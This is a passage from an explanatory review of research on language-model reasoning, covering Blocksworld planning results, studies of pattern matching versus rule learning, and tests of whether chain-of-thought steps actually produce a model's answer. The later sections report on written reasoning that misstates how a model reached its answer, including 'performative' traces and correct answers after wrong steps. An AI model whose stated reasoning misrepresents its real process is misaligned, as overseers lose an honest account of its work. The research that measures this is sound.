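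They also used disguised versions, which keep the rules of Blocksworld but change all the names. In the prompt from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the player can "attack" an object if "province" and "planet" are true of it and there is "harmony". Afterwards there is "pain". In Blocksworld, this means that one can pick up a block if it is clear and on the table and one's hand is empty, and one is then holding it. Changing the names makes no difference to a planning program. No ordinary language model solved even 5% of the disguised problems, while o1-preview solved 52.8% with names like these and 37.3% with random strings. Adding a solved example to the prompt with names like these lowered o1-preview's score to 41.6%.

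Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used far larger problems, with 5 to 477 blocks and plans that could exceed a thousand actions. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45, with one attempt at each.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
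| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 29 | 29 |

Corrêa and colleagues included examples from two other kinds of planning problem in the prompt, but none from Blocksworld. In its reasoning, the model often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach this universal algorithm with exemplars, but here the model used it without a demonstration.

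Gemini 3.1 Pro may well have learned the algorithm in training, since Blocksworld is so widely used. Replacing names with random strings doesn't rule this out, because the model consistently recognised Blocksworld from its structure alone. But it never recognised four other kinds of problem when they were disguised this way, and it solved nearly as many of those with random strings (134) as with ordinary names (141). Its ability to plan therefore doesn't depend on recalling the puzzle.

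Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked more closely at how Gemini 3 Pro solves such problems. They gave it one example, a four-block problem with its six-action plan and no reasoning. The model found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to retrieve and stack. They also rewrote the puzzle as one about detaching and attaching nodes in a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. The model could still solve large problems but began to fail earlier, at around 90 goal blocks.

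Bohnet and colleagues think the model works through the problem one step at a time, because its reasoning grew by about 47 tokens for each step in the shortest plan. This fits a step-by-step procedure, but simply drafting a plan would also take a roughly constant number of tokens per action. The summaries of its reasoning are more informative. In one, the model traces the blocks above its target one by one and lists the seven it has to clear. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model is repeating a fixed pattern.

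Their results also show a limit to the strategy. The standard problems never put two goal blocks in the same tower. When every tower held two goal blocks, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but its plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues describe its plans for the standard problems as either optimal or wrong, but they report that it solved about 58% of those problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%.

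### Which conclusions survive

Language models now solve Blocksworld problems many times larger than those on which GPT-4 failed. It was reasonable in 2024 to doubt that a model could carry out even a simple stacking procedure on a long problem, but it no longer is. Models still fail on some problems, and in Bohnet and colleagues' tests these failures clustered where the reasoning was longest, close to the model's output limit.

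Some models are still sensitive to wording. GPT-5 solved 12 problems instead of 21 when random strings replaced the names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems, and the success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only three fewer problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more, about what chance would produce, so the strongest models may have largely overcome this weakness.

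The newer results are little evidence for or against Stechly and colleagues' central claim, that exemplars don't teach a model a procedure it lacks, because no one showed the newer models the procedure. They could have learned it in training. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) confirms that training can teach a model a procedure. A transformer trained on written-out computations for problems with 5 to 40 blocks solved every Blocksworld problem in its test.

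A proper test of the claim would need exemplars of a procedure that the model is unlikely to have seen before. Stechly and colleagues came close with a variant of the last-letter task in which the model takes the first letter from the first word, the second from the second, and so on. Worked exemplars raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 1.8% to 26.0%, which was still only about half its score on the ordinary last-letter task. One of the printed failures is on a list of just two words, the same length as an exemplar. Given "Analy Daniel", the model correctly took an "a" from each word, but then went back to "Analy" for a third letter and "Daniel" for a fourth, and continued until it had written "aaaiye".

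## Matching familiar fragments or applying rules

Since 2023, several groups have trained models on narrow tasks instead of prompting them, then tested them on problems that the training left out. Some report that their models only reuse pieces of solutions from training, while others report that theirs combine known operations in thousands of new ways.

Sceptics call reusing familiar fragments "pattern matching". The term needs a definition before anyone can test for it, because a rule is also a kind of pattern. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines it for problems that people solve by a fixed procedure, such as long multiplication.

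### Long multiplication as a graph

To work out 7 × 49, a pupil multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. The pupil then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. Dziri and colleagues represent such a calculation as a computation graph, with a node for each value and arrows showing which values go into which operation. The primitive operations are one-digit multiplication, addition, taking the last digit, carrying and joining digits.

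| Value | Where it comes from | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 9 | the problem | 0 |
| 63 | 7 × 9 | 1 |
| 28 | 7 × 4 | 1 |
| 3 | last digit of 63 | 2 |
| 6 | carry from 63 | 2 |
| 34 | 28 + 6 | 3 |
| 4 | last digit of 34 | 4 |
| 3 | carry from 34 | 4 |
| 343 | joining 3, 4 and 3 | 5 |

A value's layer is the length of the longest path from the problem's digits to that value. The highest layer, here 5, is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Problems with larger numbers have deeper and wider graphs.

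A language model writes text from beginning to end, so it needs the graph as a list in which every value comes after the values it depends on. Dziri and colleagues call this linearising the graph. The resulting list is a chain of thought, similar to the working a pupil writes out.

To solve 27 × 49, a model that applies rules carries out each operation in the graph, whatever the digits are. But the graph for 27 × 49 contains the whole graph for 7 × 49, so a model that saw 7 × 49 in training could recall 343 instead of calculating it. If it also recalled 98 for 2 × 49, it would only have to add 343 and 980. Dziri and colleagues call this "linearized subgraph matching", where a subgraph is a part of a graph. Both kinds of model solve problems made of familiar pieces, but only the rule-following model should do equally well when the pieces are new.

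### Larger numbers than in training

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, giving it only the answers. The problems covered nearly every pair of numbers up to sizes such as three digits by three and four digits by two. The model was almost perfect on held-out problems of these sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplications of up to three digits by two, with the working written out. The model was again almost perfect inside that range and failed completely outside it. The same happened on logic puzzles and on a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. Small networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, so the researchers also trained for much longer, at a cost of $90,000, but this made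 no difference.

The failure with written working is the more serious one for the view that the model had learned long multiplication, since a pupil who can multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one can usually manage a four-digit one. Larger problems, though, needed more than repeating the same steps. The working refers to digits by their place ("the digit in the tens place"), and with numbers of up to three digits it never mentions a thousands place. Training also covered only a few problem sizes, partly because of the expense. Dziri and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on written working for every problem up to five digits by five would cost $700 million.

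To check whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens was to blame, they trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit. It could not solve three-by-three problems even though its training included that size. This run therefore shows that the model had trouble learning multiplication at all, and does not isolate a failure to generalise.

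When models got a product wrong, they often still got its first or last digits right. Dziri and colleagues predicted which digits would be easy by measuring how much a part of the input reveals about a part of the output:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y once the input digits X are known. The score is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, so they score 1. The two first digits score about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. Dziri and colleagues conclude that models map a few input digits directly to an output digit, which can look like reasoning. That is plausible for the first digit, where the mapping gives only a good estimate. But for the last digit, the mapping is always correct and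 is also a step of long multiplication, so a model that used the full procedure would get it right too.

### Counting the fragments

To test the matching explanation more directly, Dziri and colleagues counted how often pieces of each solution occurred in the training data. Each value in the model's working, together with everything that led to it, formed one piece. Among pieces of similar depth, those from solutions with a correct final answer occurred much more often in training than those from solutions with a wrong one. For the deepest pieces, both frequencies approached zero because the test problems were not in the training data.

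We would expect this correlation if the model relied on matching, but it could also arise without matching. Dziri and colleagues counted the pieces that the model wrote, including its mistakes. The training data contain only correct arithmetic, so if a model writes that 7 × 9 is 64, that piece and every later piece that depends on it have a frequency of zero. A model that applied the rules but made random mistakes would therefore also show lower frequencies for its wrong answers. Counting the pieces of the correct solution instead would avoid this problem. An even better test would be to make some pieces rarer in training and see whether the model then fails on new problems that need them.

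Dziri and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on four-by-two-digit multiplication, a size missing from its training on written working. Of its correct answers, 82.3% came after working with at least one error, which is harder to reconcile with a model that follows its own working. They suspect that GPT-3 had memorised many products during pretraining. If so, it was recalling whole answers rather than assembling fragments. The figure may be somewhat too high, because they counted any value absent from their reference solution as an error, even if it came from a harmless detour.

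### A definition that makes predictions

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines matching so that its limits can be predicted before a model is tested. In the simplest task, the input is three symbols. A hidden table maps the first two to an intermediate value, and a second table maps that value and the third symbol to the answer. The model is given only inputs and answers.

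Suppose "p q" and "r s" lead to the same intermediate value, so they give the same answer whatever the third symbol is. A learner that sees them agree when followed by u and by v can guess that they are interchangeable. If it knows the answer for "p q w", it can then predict the answer for the unseen "r s w".

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and the answers always agree in those contexts. Coverage is the set of all inputs reachable from a training example by repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments. They define pattern matching as generalisation within coverage, so generalising beyond it requires some other mechanism.

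They filled the tables at random, using 50 symbols, and trained small transformers from scratch. With 5,000 training examples, every relevant test input was within coverage for k = 1, so a perfect matcher could have solved them all, but the transformers needed more evidence. In a run with 10,000 examples, they learned inputs backed by many shared contexts much sooner than inputs backed by few, which still lagged after 50,000 passes through the data. Because the tables were random, no input was harder than another in any other way. This makes the link between evidence and accuracy far more convincing than the one in the multiplication study.

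Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. It could not have been higher, because these inputs used a table entry that the model had never seen, and nobody can work out a random entry. Since random tables contain no rule to discover, the experiment shows how far matching can take a transformer, but does not show that a transformer will match when a rule is available. Chang and colleagues name two other routes to generalisation, which rely on the properties of an operation or on the same operation being used in different places. Multiplication has both, since the order of the numbers does not matter and the same one-digit products recur in every column.

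Matching in this sense is more than a crude lookup. Inside the network, fragments with the same intermediate value came to have similar representations, and the similarity was greater where the evidence was stronger. The model had in effect learned that there was a hidden value, although that value was not given in any training example.

This broke down when one symbol affected the answer by two routes. The model then represented the same intermediate value differently in different contexts and became less accurate. Training on written steps reduced the amount of data needed, but did not fully solve the problem unless the training data covered nearly all combinations. Long multiplication also has such routes, since in 27 × 49 the 9 is multiplied by both the 7 and the 2.

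### Two operations on letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the best-known recent case for the sceptical view in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. Their problems use short strings of letters and two possible operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each task gives two operations to apply in order, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer. For APPL and "replace, then move", it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

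Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth. The models got 100% of the full solutions right for the familiar pairs and 0.01% for the new one. On the new pair, they wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost always gave the wrong answer.

In another experiment, a model trained only on "replace, then move" was tested on "move, then replace". It never wrote the correct intermediate string, but its final answers were all correct because the two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models follow the most similar path from training, whether or not it fits the problem.

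The failures are striking, but little in the training data required the models to learn two separate operations. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, replacing each letter twice restores the original string, and the two mixed pairs give the same answer. If "move, then move" is the held-back pair, the three training pairs produce only two kinds of final answer: the original string, and the replaced string with its first letter at the end. A model could choose between them by checking whether the two named operations are the same, without learning to apply the second operation to the string it has just written. When training includes only one pair, the names never change, so the model can fit the data without using them.

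This objection is weaker against a later test, in which Zhao and colleagues combined moving with reversing the string. The order matters there, yet the models still got only 7% to 9% of solutions right on a pair of operations held back from three. In other tests, one or both operations were missing from training, and the models scored zero. The zero scores are not evidence about reasoning, since no learner could know what an unfamiliar name stands for.

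The models quickly learned to solve the missing combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that models need similar patterns in their training data. But the models can't have been storing answers string by string, since a few examples let them solve the combination for other strings. They had evidently learned something reusable, even if they didn't apply it to this combination until they had seen examples.

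The results were similar for larger, pretrained models. After fine-tuning on the same kind of data, Llama 3 8B solved 8.52% of problems with the new combination and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01%.

### What the theorem proves

Zhao and colleagues present a theorem as the foundation for their view. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the model's expected error on test problems, and R_train is its average error on n training examples. B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

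The right-hand side of the inequality is only an upper bound on the error. It grows with this distance, but that does not prove that models must get worse. For example, a calculator that never makes a mistake satisfies the inequality at every distance.

Once Δ reaches one half, the inequality gives no useful bound, because its middle term is then at least B and no error can be larger than B. Every test on a held-back pair falls in this region, because the training and test problems have nothing in common and Δ is 1. The theorem therefore places no limit on the error in the experiments it is meant to explain. The derivation also treats the model as if someone had chosen it before drawing the training examples, which isn't true of a model trained on them.

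A second theorem in the paper concludes that success falls exponentially as problems become more novel. But its proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one. That effect is what is in dispute, so the proof can't establish it, and the case for a "mirage" has to rest on the experiments.

### Twenty-one operations

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had already run a similar experiment with more operations, and their models generalised very well. Their inputs are strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Each operation replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table, and each task applies five operations in a row. In the main version, each of the five steps has four operations of its own and the option of doing nothing, which gives 21 operations,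 counting "do nothing" once, and 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences.

Transformers trained to write the string after every operation solved almost all 3,125 combinations of operations after seeing only about 30 to 100 of them in training. A model that could only reproduce combinations from training would have failed on about 97% of the 3,125.

Models needed to write the intermediate strings to handle new combinations. Those trained to give only the final string failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues explain that such a model has to perform all five operations in one pass through its layers, which run in a fixed order. If it learns operation F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can do F then G, but to do G then F it needs a second copy of F in a layer after G. A model that writes each string can start a new pass for each operation.

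Models did sometimes generalise without written steps. When one operation replaced symbols and the other rearranged their positions, training on 250 of the 625 pairs of operations was enough for them to generalise. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that it helps if the operations act on separate features of the input.

Models trained only on single operations, with "do nothing" in the other four positions, did not learn to combine them, even when they wrote the steps. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning, likewise found that training on combined tasks led to better generalisation than training on isolated ones.

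Ramesh and colleagues could see roughly how a one-layer model worked. At each step, the attention layer, which selects earlier text to draw on, picked out the name of the current operation and the symbol to change. The next part of the network then replaced the symbol. The network had memorised the replacement tables, but it used them in a procedure that doesn't depend on the particular combination of operations: choose the named operation, apply it to the latest string and repeat.

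In the main version of the procedure, each operation belonged to one of five positions, and the near-perfect results were only for combinations that kept to this arrangement. If any of the 21 operations can go in any position, there are about 4 million combinations. Models trained on some out-of-place examples solved part of this larger set, but they did worse as more operations were out of place, and none of the training mixtures produced full generalisation. Testing models on out-of-place operations is close to Hadley's test of strong systematicity.

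### Training with and without steps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, also found that the result depended on whether the model wrote out steps. They invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with facts in the form of "the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." A two-step question links two facts through a shared entity, as a question about the capital of a country does. The model learned every fact separately, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question during training. The test used two-step questions built only from that 5%, so it resembles SCAN's "jump" split.

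A transformer trained without the intermediate entity eventually learned to answer new two-step questions about the other 95% of the facts, but it made no progress on questions about the held-back facts, even after millions of training steps. A transformer trained to write the intermediate entity mastered new questions about the 95% within about 4,000 training steps and later generalised to the held-back facts.

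Yao and colleagues also put errors into the training data. The model was largely unaffected when fewer than about a fifth of the examples had a wrong final entity, but errors in both entities did much more damage. Yao and colleagues also explain mathematically why models without written steps fail, but their explanation has the same weakness as Zhao and colleagues' theorem because it rests on an upper bound on error.

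*Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of showing a model different amounts of working on three kinds of task. The first is to find the length of the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. The second is to count the ways of reaching the end of a path in moves of one, two or three places when some places are forbidden. The third is to recover a set of equations from examples and use them to calculate new values. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for problem sizes that were in training and for new sizes.

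| Task | Answers only, trained sizes | Answers only, new sizes | With steps, trained sizes | With steps, new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising sequences | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
| Counting paths | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Equations, first test | 39 | 2 | 100 | 95.9 |
| Equations, second test | 49 | 12.6 | 95 | 90.5 |

More data did not make up for missing steps. On the first two tasks, models trained on answers alone reached only about 30% on new sizes, even with 10 million examples. The steps also had to be fairly complete. When Wang and colleagues kept only a random 30% to 50% of the steps, the models did much worse on new sizes. Random deletion makes the working irregular as well as shorter, so working that was brief but consistent might not do as badly.

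Accuracy also depended on what each step repeated. In the equation task, restating the relevant conditions at each step raised accuracy on new problems from 12.6% to 94.7% in one test and from 55.8% to 95.2% in the other.

In the first two tasks, the test sizes fell between the training sizes. Wang and colleagues trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested on lists of 10, and trained on paths of 20 and 40 places and tested on paths of 30. Success on these tests is therefore weaker evidence than length generalisation would be. It still requires a model to do more than reproduce solutions of a fixed length, and the models trained on answers alone mostly failed these tests.

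### Whether variety explains the conflict

The studies differ in how many operations the models learned, how many combinations they saw and whether their training included written steps.

| Study | Operations | Seen in training | Written steps | Result on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | 3 of 4 pairs | yes | 0.01% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 21 | about 30–100 of 3,125 combinations | yes | nearly all correct |
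| Ramesh and colleagues | 21 | 2,000 of 3,125 combinations | no | failure |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 50, of two kinds | 250 of 625 pairs | no | success |
| Yao and colleagues | 200 relations | two-step questions on 95% of facts | yes | success |
| Yao and colleagues | 200 relations | two-step questions on 95% of facts | no | failure |
| Chang and colleagues | 2 random tables | 10,000 examples | no | better with more shared contexts |
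| Wang and colleagues | one procedure per task | two lengths, in two of the tasks | yes | 75–96% |
| Dziri and colleagues | long multiplication | sizes up to 3 × 2 digits | yes | failure on larger sizes |

The sharpest conflict in the results is that models that saw three of four pairs failed, while models that saw about 3% of the combinations or less succeeded. Both groups wrote out their steps, and in both main tests the models had already seen every operation in the position where they had to use it. The share of combinations seen can't explain the difference, because the models that saw a smaller share did better.

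The number of different operations each one is combined with could explain this. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, when "move" was the second operation, it always came after "replace". A model could treat the two as a single unit without being penalised in training. With 21 operations and dozens of combinations, each operation appears with many others, so it becomes easier to learn the operations separately than to learn every combination.

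Results on length fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues' models trained only on four-letter strings and solved no problems with three or five letters. Their accuracy improved when the researchers packed the training text so that it exposed the models to a range of lengths. Wang and colleagues' models trained on two lengths and handled a length in between. In the multiplication study, GPT-3's training data included nearly every digit in every place up to a certain size, but it covered only a few sizes, and GPT-3 failed on other sizes.

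Variety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ramesh and colleagues' models had 2,000 combinations to learn from and still failed when they could not write the intermediate strings. Llama 3 and Qwen3 were pretrained on an enormous variety of tasks, but this helped them little or not at all with two newly named operations after narrow fine-tuning. The two main experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of operations per task and the scoring. Zhao and colleagues required the whole solution to be right, while Ramesh and colleagues averaged accuracy over the symbols of the final string. A direct test would keep the letter strings and the training method but raise the number of operations from two to twenty.

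A model that needs varied examples may still be learning rules, because several rules fit three pairs of operations and a learner needs some reason to choose the intended one. Lake and Baroni's human participants brought expectations about language to their task, whereas a transformer trained from scratch has no earlier experience of language. The failures on out-of-place operations are better evidence against a fully general rule, because those models had seen many combinations and still could not use every operation in every position.

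A prompt with two examples provides very little variety, so if a pretrained model then solves much longer problems, most of that ability must come from its earlier training.

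## Whether the written steps produce the answer

If most of a prompted model's ability comes from its training, the reasoning in the exemplars may matter little, but the reasoning that the model writes for itself could still matter a great deal. So when researchers put nonsense into the exemplars and accuracy holds up, this doesn't show that written reasoning is useless. A model may learn only to write steps from a bad exemplar, then write good steps of its own and depend on them for its answer.

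### Exemplars with faulty reasoning

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote exemplars so that the reasoning made no sense but the final answer stayed right. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The ordinary exemplar adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister had 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, which is not in the problem, to get 39.

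The study tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts. Other versions of the prompt shuffled the order of the reasoning or replaced it with steps about something else. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and, for Bamboogle, a score out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer.

| Exemplars | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
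|---|---|---|
| No steps (direct prompting) | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Exemplars with invalid reasoning gave about three quarters of the gain over direct prompting that valid ones did. When the model's answer was right, its own steps were almost always sound, so it had not copied the faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues doubt that valid and invalid exemplars have systematically different effects, but their figures suggest a modest difference. Of the 196 GSM8K problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 134 with the valid one.

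Critics objected that such studies used only a few easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore tried invalid exemplars on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because earlier models had scored below the average person on them. They could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex. On average, Codex did nearly as well with invalid exemplars as with valid ones, and better than it did with direct prompting. The researchers also found mistakes in the published exemplars for three of the tasks. In one, −41 becomes −61 in the middle of a multiplication, but the final answer is still right.

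Schaeffer and colleagues exaggerate when they call the reasoning in their exemplars completely illogical. Their exemplar for true-or-false expressions does turn "not not True" into "not True", on the false grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. But it begins with the correct rules that brackets come first and that "not" takes priority over "and" and "or", and a model could learn something useful from those.

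A few invalid exemplars seem to affect later models just as little. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that they barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on GSM8K, and Stechly and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4 Turbo.

In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that bad exemplars can change the answers of open-weight models if there are enough of them. In exemplars for GSM8K, they swapped plus with minus and times with divide in the reasoning but kept the correct final answers. With four or five such exemplars, accuracy was about the same as with correct ones. With 40, it fell by about half, as it did on questions about dates when the reasoning contained wrong dates. On coin flips, exemplars with correct reasoning but the opposite answer eventually led an 8-billion-parameter model to reverse its answers.

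The coin-flip result shows that exemplars can teach a model something that contradicts its training. The GSM8K result is less clear, because the models may have learned the swapped operations, or the swap may only have disrupted their answers. Checking whether their wrong answers match what the swapped operations would give could show which happened.

Yang and colleagues also gave models exemplars for the wrong task, such as coin flips before a mathematics problem. The models still did mathematics, and some of these prompts worked nearly as well as mathematical exemplars. The 11.0% in the table for unrelated steps comes from a different kind of exemplar, in which Wang and colleagues put steps about one subject under a question about another. The steps in a coin-flip exemplar deal with the question above them, so a model that imitates it will work through whatever question comes next, whereas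 a model that imitates a mismatched exemplar will write steps that don't address the question.

### Cutting and corrupting the model's own steps

Researchers test whether a model depends on its written steps by changing them and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

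In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model continued the calculation and got 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%.

The effect of the steps varied widely. On a set of algebra problems, the complete reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but the model already got 82% to 96% of those questions right without any steps. The steps could also change answers often without improving accuracy much. On a set of logic questions, they changed the answer more often than on any set except algebra, but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

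On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 175-billion-weight model's answers less often than those of a 13-billion-weight model. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning, meaning it less accurately represents how the model reached its answer. The evidence is indirect because a larger model can more often get the answer without steps, and when the answer is the same with and without them, comparing answers can't show whether the model used the steps.

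Splitting a problem into subquestions, as least-to-most prompting does, seems to make the final answer depend more on the written steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that mistakes in the answers to subquestions changed a model's final answer much more often than mistakes in a chain of thought did.

Tests that insert mistakes are harder to interpret with reasoning models. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that nine open-weight reasoning models nearly always reached the right answer even when their reasoning was interrupted with wrong steps, false facts, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the transcripts, a model responds to a false fact by writing "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and correcting it. Under the earlier test, an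 unchanged answer meant that the model was ignoring its steps, but it can also come from a model that follows its written reasoning closely. The models may recover less well on harder problems, since the study used only problems that all nine could already solve.

Paraphrasing the reasoning had more effect than most of the mistakes. When another model paraphrased it, many expressions of doubt were lost, and the reasoning models then continued in the same confident style and made more errors. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, but their model's reasoning was usually three to six sentences long and probably included little checking.

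Not every step affects the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that reasoning models assigned to their final answer after each step. It often jumped to a high level in a single step and stayed there, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The later steps may still have been checks, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged.

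In other cases the steps did not produce the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 89% throughout 15 written steps, even though its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58.

### Changing a step inside the network

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether the answer depends on the written steps by intervening in the network itself. Each problem gives facts about invented words in the form "The r of X is Y". The model must follow a chain of two to six facts and write each result as a step.

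The researchers change one fact in the problem so that one step gives a different word, and record the model's internal activity where it writes that word. They then insert the recorded activity at the same step in the original problem. If the model uses that step, it should now give the answer that follows from the different word.

Qwen3-4B gave exactly that answer in 76.9% of cases, but in only 11.3% when the researchers inserted the same activity at a random place. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps, especially in long problems. Its rate fell from 68% on problems with two lookups to 30% on those with six. These results cover only problems that the models had originally answered correctly, so the smaller model was solving long problems partly without using its written steps.

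Editing the written word changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 88.2% of cases, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates a model's reliance on its steps. But text editing may be a more complete intervention than inserting the recorded activity, which they did at only one layer at a time. Even when they applied their method to the fact in the prompt, it changed only 83% of answers.

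### Right answers after wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues' small models could write a correct intermediate string and then a wrong answer. Models can also reach a correct answer after writing a wrong step. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared each written step with the correct one in three tasks that take 5 to 50 steps: rearranging a three-by-three grid of numbers, updating seven variables, and keeping track of alliances and rivalries among ten agents. Across five models, 14.5% of correct answers came after at least one wrong step.

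The share depends heavily on the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 8% on the variables and 56% on the alliances. But the model solved only about 25 of the 400 alliance problems, so the 56% is about 14 answers. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and all are now old.

On the grid task, 21% of Claude's correct answers followed a wrong step. Chapra and colleagues regard such answers as lucky guesses, but a model is unlikely to guess the arrangement of nine numbers. Claude more probably recovered from its mistake, or never relied on the grid it wrote down. In either case, its written steps leave out part of how it reached the answer.

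### Dots in place of steps

Writing dots in place of steps barely helped Wei and colleagues' model and did not help the one Lanham and colleagues tested. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a small transformer with 34 million weights can learn to use the dots for computation.

Researchers trained a transformer to decide whether a list of digit pairs contains three that add up to zero, when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 contains three such pairs, because the first digits of the last three pairs add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7). The transformer solved the task perfectly with dots before the answer, but did much worse without them, even after five times as much training.

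Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. It can add 10 and 73 at one dot and 10 and 27 at another, and a later layer can check whether any sum has a match in the list. The transformer learned to use the dots only when its training also included written sums of this kind, which it could compute in parallel. Training on steps that built on one another did not teach it to do so. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots let a model do more computation in parallel, whereas written steps also let it use one result to work out the next.

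Filler text now makes large language models somewhat more accurate without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), either dots or counting raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step task about the positions of letters. Including a count to 50 in the prompt raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, another open-weight model, from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that required adding numbers from two facts. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, where the model could use it to work on the question.

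### How much models solve without steps

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, requiring them to answer immediately. For each model, they estimated how long a person needs to answer questions that the model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. These times have doubled roughly every year since 2019.

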